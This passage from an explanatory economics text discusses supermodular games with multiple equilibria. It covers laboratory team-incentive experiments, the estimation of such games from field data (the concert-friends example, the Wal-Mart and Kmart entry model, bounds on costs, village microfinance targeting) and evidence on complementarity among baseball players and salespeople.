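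Supermodularity is less helpful when there are several equilibria. Chen and Gazzale cite a 1998 experiment by Cox and Walker in which two firms choose quantities, a game that becomes supermodular if we reverse the ordering of one firm's quantities. When there was a single stable equilibrium, participants learned to play it after a few rounds. In another version, which had an unstable equilibrium in the middle and one at each extreme, participants played none of the three. So even when the middle equilibrium is unstable, we can't assume that players will reach the largest or smallest one, at least within the length of an experiment.

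### Laboratory teams and lasting organizations

Brandts and Cooper delayed the higher bonus in some groups until after 20 rounds of failure instead of ten. The delay slightly weakened the bonus's effect, mainly because employees who tried a higher effort gave up sooner when others didn't follow. But ten extra rounds last only minutes, so this result is weak evidence about workers who have watched several attempts at reform fail over ten years.

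Time may also change how people react to unequal pay. The lowest-paid agents in Goerg and colleagues' experiment tolerated it for six rounds with strangers. An employee who learns that an identical colleague earns much more has months to complain, look for another job or demand a reason. A laboratory agent cannot leave, and the employer cannot replace him. Turnover could destroy a team's trust, but it could also remove the one member who keeps everyone else's effort low.

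The experiments also give people better information than most workers have. Participants see exact payoffs for every combination of choices, and effort is a number they select on a screen. In a real team, a colleague who fails may have been lazy, unlucky or badly trained. If the others cannot tell which, they may stop working after an honest mistake or keep trusting someone who is shirking. Average earnings in the first bonus experiment, about $26 or €21, are also small compared with a salary.

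Some design choices make the laboratory harsher than a typical workplace. Brandts and Cooper deliberately chose a technology in which one idle worker wastes everyone else's effort, and they did not let the manager reward individuals. Many organizations can recover more easily. Brandts also warns against concluding that communication is generally more important than pay, because coordination was the central problem in the game. When a worker's output depends mostly on his own effort, communication would not solve the principal's problem, and a larger bonus might help more than it did in these experimental firms.

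## Field data and the estimation of games with several equilibria

Unlike an experimenter, a researcher who studies a real team sees only what people do and has to infer their payoffs. Suppose the four identical agents all work for bonuses of 5, but the researcher doesn't know their cost of effort. If teams always play the largest equilibrium, effort costs each agent at most 5 × 0.40 = 2. If they always play the smallest, it costs at most 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, because otherwise nobody would work. The same behaviour could therefore mean that effort costs little, or that it costs more and the team plays the largest equilibrium.

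Data on many groups may not settle the question. Graham and Pelican (2023), in *Scenario Sampling for Large Supermodular Games*, give the example of two friends who decide whether to go to a concert. Each gains a from going, plus δ if the other goes too, minus a random distaste for concerts that the researcher can't see. Suppose that both friends go in 71% of pairs, one goes in 16% and neither goes in 13%. If the distastes are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, two explanations fit these figures equally well:

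| | Pairs play the largest equilibrium | Pairs play the smallest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from going, a | 0 | 0.34 |
| Extra gain if the friend goes, δ | 1 | 0.81 |
| Pairs with two equilibria | 12% | 6% |
| People who would go without their friend | 50% | 63% |

Something that changes only one friend's payoff can help distinguish the two explanations. If a free ticket and a generous gift made one friend certain to go, the other would go 84% of the time under the first explanation and 88% under the second. Elie Tamer proposed a condition of this kind in 2003 for games with two players and two actions. In larger games, researchers often assume a particular equilibrium instead.

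### Estimating a game from an assumed equilibrium

Graham and Pelican assume that players choose the equilibrium with the least action. Both friends then go only if at least one would go alone and the other would go with company. This gives every outcome a definite probability for any a and δ, and the researcher looks for the values that make the observed outcomes most likely. She can't simply estimate how each person's choice varies with the friend's, because someone who loves concerts draws the friend along, so the friend's attendance partly reflects that person's own taste.

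In a large game, random draws of the players' tastes would almost never reproduce the observed outcome. Graham and Pelican therefore draw the tastes one at a time and restrict each draw so that the observed outcome remains possible. For example, if the first friend wants company, they draw the second friend's taste only from values at which she would go alone. They then correct for the restrictions. This method let them study links among 116 households in Nyakatoke, a Tanzanian village, as a game with more than 13,000 decisions.

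Jia (2008), in *What Happens When Wal-Mart Comes to Town*, estimated a game between the discount chains Kmart and Wal-Mart in 2,065 small and medium-sized American counties. A chain's profit from a store depends on the size of the market, the presence of the rival, the number of small shops and the distance to the chain's other stores. Nearby stores of the same chain raise one another's profits, for instance by sharing delivery and advertising costs.

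Each chain has more than 10⁶⁰⁰ possible sets of locations. Jia narrows them down using the condition that the best set includes a store exactly when that store adds to the chain's total profit, given the others. Starting with stores everywhere and repeatedly applying this condition gives an upper bound on the best set. Starting with no stores gives a lower bound, and Jia then needs to check only the sets between the two bounds.

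The chains are rivals, so the game becomes supermodular only when Jia reverses the order of one chain's actions. To find the equilibrium that is best for Kmart, she starts with no Wal-Mart stores and lets the chains choose best responses in turn. From one round to the next, Kmart's set of stores can only shrink and Wal-Mart's can only grow, and the process stops when neither changes. Starting with no Kmart stores gives the equilibrium that is best for Wal-Mart.

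The estimation puts this calculation inside a search for the model's 29 parameters:

1. Jia guesses the parameters and draws random profit shocks for the counties, the chains and the small shops.
2. She calculates how many small shops would have opened before the chains arrived. She then solves the game between the chains, taking into account how small shops would respond.
3. She repeats this for 150 sets of draws and compares the average predictions with the data. The comparison covers the number of stores of each type, how often the chains share a county, how their stores cluster, and how all this varies with market size.
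4. She changes the parameters, keeping the same random draws, until the predictions are as close to the data as possible. The final weights and margins of error allow for links between counties up to 50 miles apart.

In her main estimates, Jia assumed that the firms play the equilibrium that is best for Kmart, because Kmart grew out of an older firm and may have moved first. She repeated the estimation with the equilibrium that is best for Wal-Mart, and with one that favours Wal-Mart in the South and Kmart elsewhere. The effects on profit below are in standard deviations of the part of profit that the researcher can't observe.

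| | Best for Kmart | Best for Wal-Mart | Regional advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kmart's effect on Wal-Mart's profit, 1988 | −1.10 | −1.18 | −1.13 |
| Wal-Mart's effect on Kmart's profit, 1997 | −0.74 | −0.77 | −0.59 |
| Misfit to the data, 1988 | 120.3 | 120.8 | 136.7 |
| Misfit to the data, 1997 | 108.7 | 105.0 | 103.9 |

The estimates are similar, and the data provide little basis for choosing between the two chains' favourite equilibria. The choice hardly affects the predictions, since the two extreme equilibria differ in only 1.1% to 2.0% of counties, depending on the year and the estimates. For 1988, the model predicts 437 Kmart stores in Kmart's favourite equilibrium and 413 in Wal-Mart's. If Kmart's profits rose by as much as a 10% larger population would raise them, it would have 45 more stores in either equilibrium.

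Multiple equilibria are rare here because the counties and the chains differ so much. Leaving aside the links between counties, there are two equilibria only where each chain could make a profit alone but neither could if both entered. A team of identical agents whose efforts strongly reinforce one another is a very different case, so Jia's result gives its principal little reason to expect a single equilibrium. Jia also took the stores in large cities as given, and multiple equilibria might be more common if the model also explained those.

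Jia attributes the clustering of stores to the benefits of having other stores nearby, but neighbouring counties may also share advantages that she can't observe. She assumes that such advantages are independent across counties.

### Using the extremes as bounds

A more cautious researcher can leave the choice of equilibrium open. Molinari and Rosen (2007), in *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Games*, show how to do this without even assuming that the players reach an equilibrium. Their method uses the smallest and largest equilibria, which also bound all rationalizable actions.

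Suppose two firms have the same unknown unit cost, and each sells 10 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price. Neither would charge more than 10, and both charge 4.67. What the researcher can infer about their cost depends on how far she trusts their reasoning:

| Assumption about the firms | Possible unit cost |
|---|---|
| Each avoids dominated prices | 0 to 4.33 |
| Each also expects its rival to do so | 1.47 to 2.47 |
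| One more step of this reasoning | 1.87 to 2.11 |
| Nash equilibrium | 2 |

Molinari and Rosen use data from many markets to turn such bounds into inequalities that must hold on average. These inequalities may give a range of values for each cost parameter instead of a single estimate. Demand is easier to estimate, because the researcher can use prices and quantities whether or not the firms are in equilibrium.

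The bounds converge to a single cost here because the pricing game has only one equilibrium. When a game has several, a gap remains between the bounds even with unlimited reasoning. Suppose effort costs vary between teams of four but not within them, and 60% of teams work for bonuses of 5. Without assuming which equilibrium teams play, the researcher learns only that at most 60% of teams have costs below 0.25 and at least 60% have costs of 2 or less.

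### Choosing whom to inform in a village

Even a researcher who knows which equilibrium people play now can't be sure they would play the corresponding one under a new policy. Wang (2024), in *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria*, therefore judges each policy by its smallest equilibrium. The planner can treat a limited number of people in a network and chooses them to maximize participation in that equilibrium. Wang adds that play tends to converge to the smallest equilibrium when doing nothing is the default.

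Complementarity makes this criterion practical. In a supermodular game, everyone's probability of participating is lowest in the same equilibrium, which Wang finds by best-response iteration starting from the lowest strategy profile. In other games, the worst equilibrium for one person may be a good one for a neighbour, so adding up everyone's worst case can be too pessimistic. Wang's algorithm treats one person at a time, always choosing the person whose treatment would raise participation the most. This may miss the best combination, but she derives a limit on how far the result can fall short of it.

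Wang applied the method to a microfinance programme in 43 villages in Karnataka, India. The lender, Bharatha Swamukti Samsthe (BSS), had invited influential people such as teachers and shopkeepers to information meetings. She estimated how each household's decision to borrow depended on its own characteristics, on invitations and on its neighbours' expected decisions. She found complementarity in 16 villages. For these, she chose new households to invite without changing the number of invitations.

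Under BSS's invitations, the estimated model has several equilibria in four of the 16 villages. The table gives the share of households that borrow in each of these villages, with a range where the extreme equilibria differ.

| Village | Observed | Model, BSS's invitations | Model, random invitations | Model, Wang's invitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 4–7% | 3–4% | 13–16% |
| 3 | 18% | 17–23% | 25% | 37% |
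| 6 | 17% | 15–19% | 17% | 39% |
| 12 | 10% | 9–10% | 11% | 30% |

Across the 16 villages, Wang's choices raise predicted borrowing in the smallest equilibrium by 20% to 270%, with an average of 116%. In every village, the smallest equilibrium under her choices has more borrowers than the largest under BSS's. Most of this gain comes from inviting different people, since the gap between the smallest and largest equilibria under BSS's invitations never exceeds six percentage points. Wang suggests that BSS's well-connected invitees may have had other sources of credit and so needed the loans less.

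These are model predictions, and nobody has tried the new invitations in the villages. BSS did not choose its invitees at random, so the estimated effects of the meetings may reflect differences between households. The model also fits one village badly, predicting that 48% of households would borrow under BSS's invitations when only 19% did. Neighbours often resemble one another, so some of the apparent complementarity may come from their similar needs.

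### Baseball players and salespeople

Evidence on paid teams usually concerns whether one worker's performance affects another's. Gould and Winter (2009) studied this in *Interactions between Workers and the Technology of Production*, using data on baseball players from 1970 to 2003. In their theory, when a worker's colleagues try harder, he also tries harder if their efforts are complements, and tries less hard if they are substitutes.

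The working-paper version, Gould and Winter (2007), derives this from a model in which the second of two workers sees whether the first has completed his task. Suppose effort costs 1 and raises a worker's chance of completing his task from 0.4 to 0.9. The project succeeds with probability 0, 0.2 or 0.8 when zero, one or two tasks are complete. A bonus of 3.33 is enough to make the second worker try after the first has succeeded, but he would need 10 to try after a failure. Unless the project is very valuable, the principal does best to pay the lower bonus and accept that the second worker won't try if the first fails. If one completed task gave a 0.6 chance of success instead of 0.2, the second worker would need the higher bonus after a success and the lower one after a failure.

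Players on a baseball team can be complements or substitutes. Batters are often complements, because it usually takes several of them to score a run. Batting and pitching are substitutes, because preventing a run helps a team as much as scoring one. Gould and Winter found that a player's batting average rose with his teammates' batting but fell with the quality of the team's pitching. Pitchers did better when the team's other pitchers were better, but the team's batting did not affect their performance.

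Peer pressure should push everyone's effort in the same direction, so it alone would not explain why good pitching goes with worse batting. Gould and Winter compared each player with himself in other years, so the results do not simply reflect good players joining good teams. To deal with events that affect a whole team in one season, they also measured teammates by their lifetime records instead of their current performance. This measure changes only when a player's teammates change, and the results were similar.

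The study measures performance, however, and a batter may do better among good batters without trying harder. For example, opposing pitchers may be less willing to walk him if the next batter is dangerous. The results for pitchers also fit the theory less well, since the theory predicts that pitchers slacken when their team bats well.

Even clear evidence of complementarity would not show that a team has several equilibria. If each player raises his effort by less than one unit when all his teammates raise theirs by one, there is only one equilibrium. A positive average response is compatible with such small responses throughout, but also with much steeper responses at some effort levels, which could create several equilibria.

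Kambhampati cites salespeople as an example of joint pay for independent work. Their sales were related, but they worked alone, so a shared production process cannot explain the link. Rees, Zax and Herries (2003), in *Interdependence in worker productivity*, conclude that group pay, peer pressure, a common supervisor or an exchange of information could each account for it.

The relationship seemed weakest among workers with the strongest individual incentives. It was important among workers with none, and Rees and colleagues conclude that peer pressure must influence them strongly. Only some forms of group pay, such as a bonus for joint success, create complementarity by themselves.

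When some groups sell more than others under identical contracts, they could have settled on different equilibria, or their supervisors could differ. A firm could learn more by giving randomly chosen groups a temporary bonus and tracking their sales after it ended. If sales stayed high, the groups might have moved to a better equilibrium, although they might also have learned to sell better. If sales fell back at once, the earlier rise was more likely due to the bonus itself.
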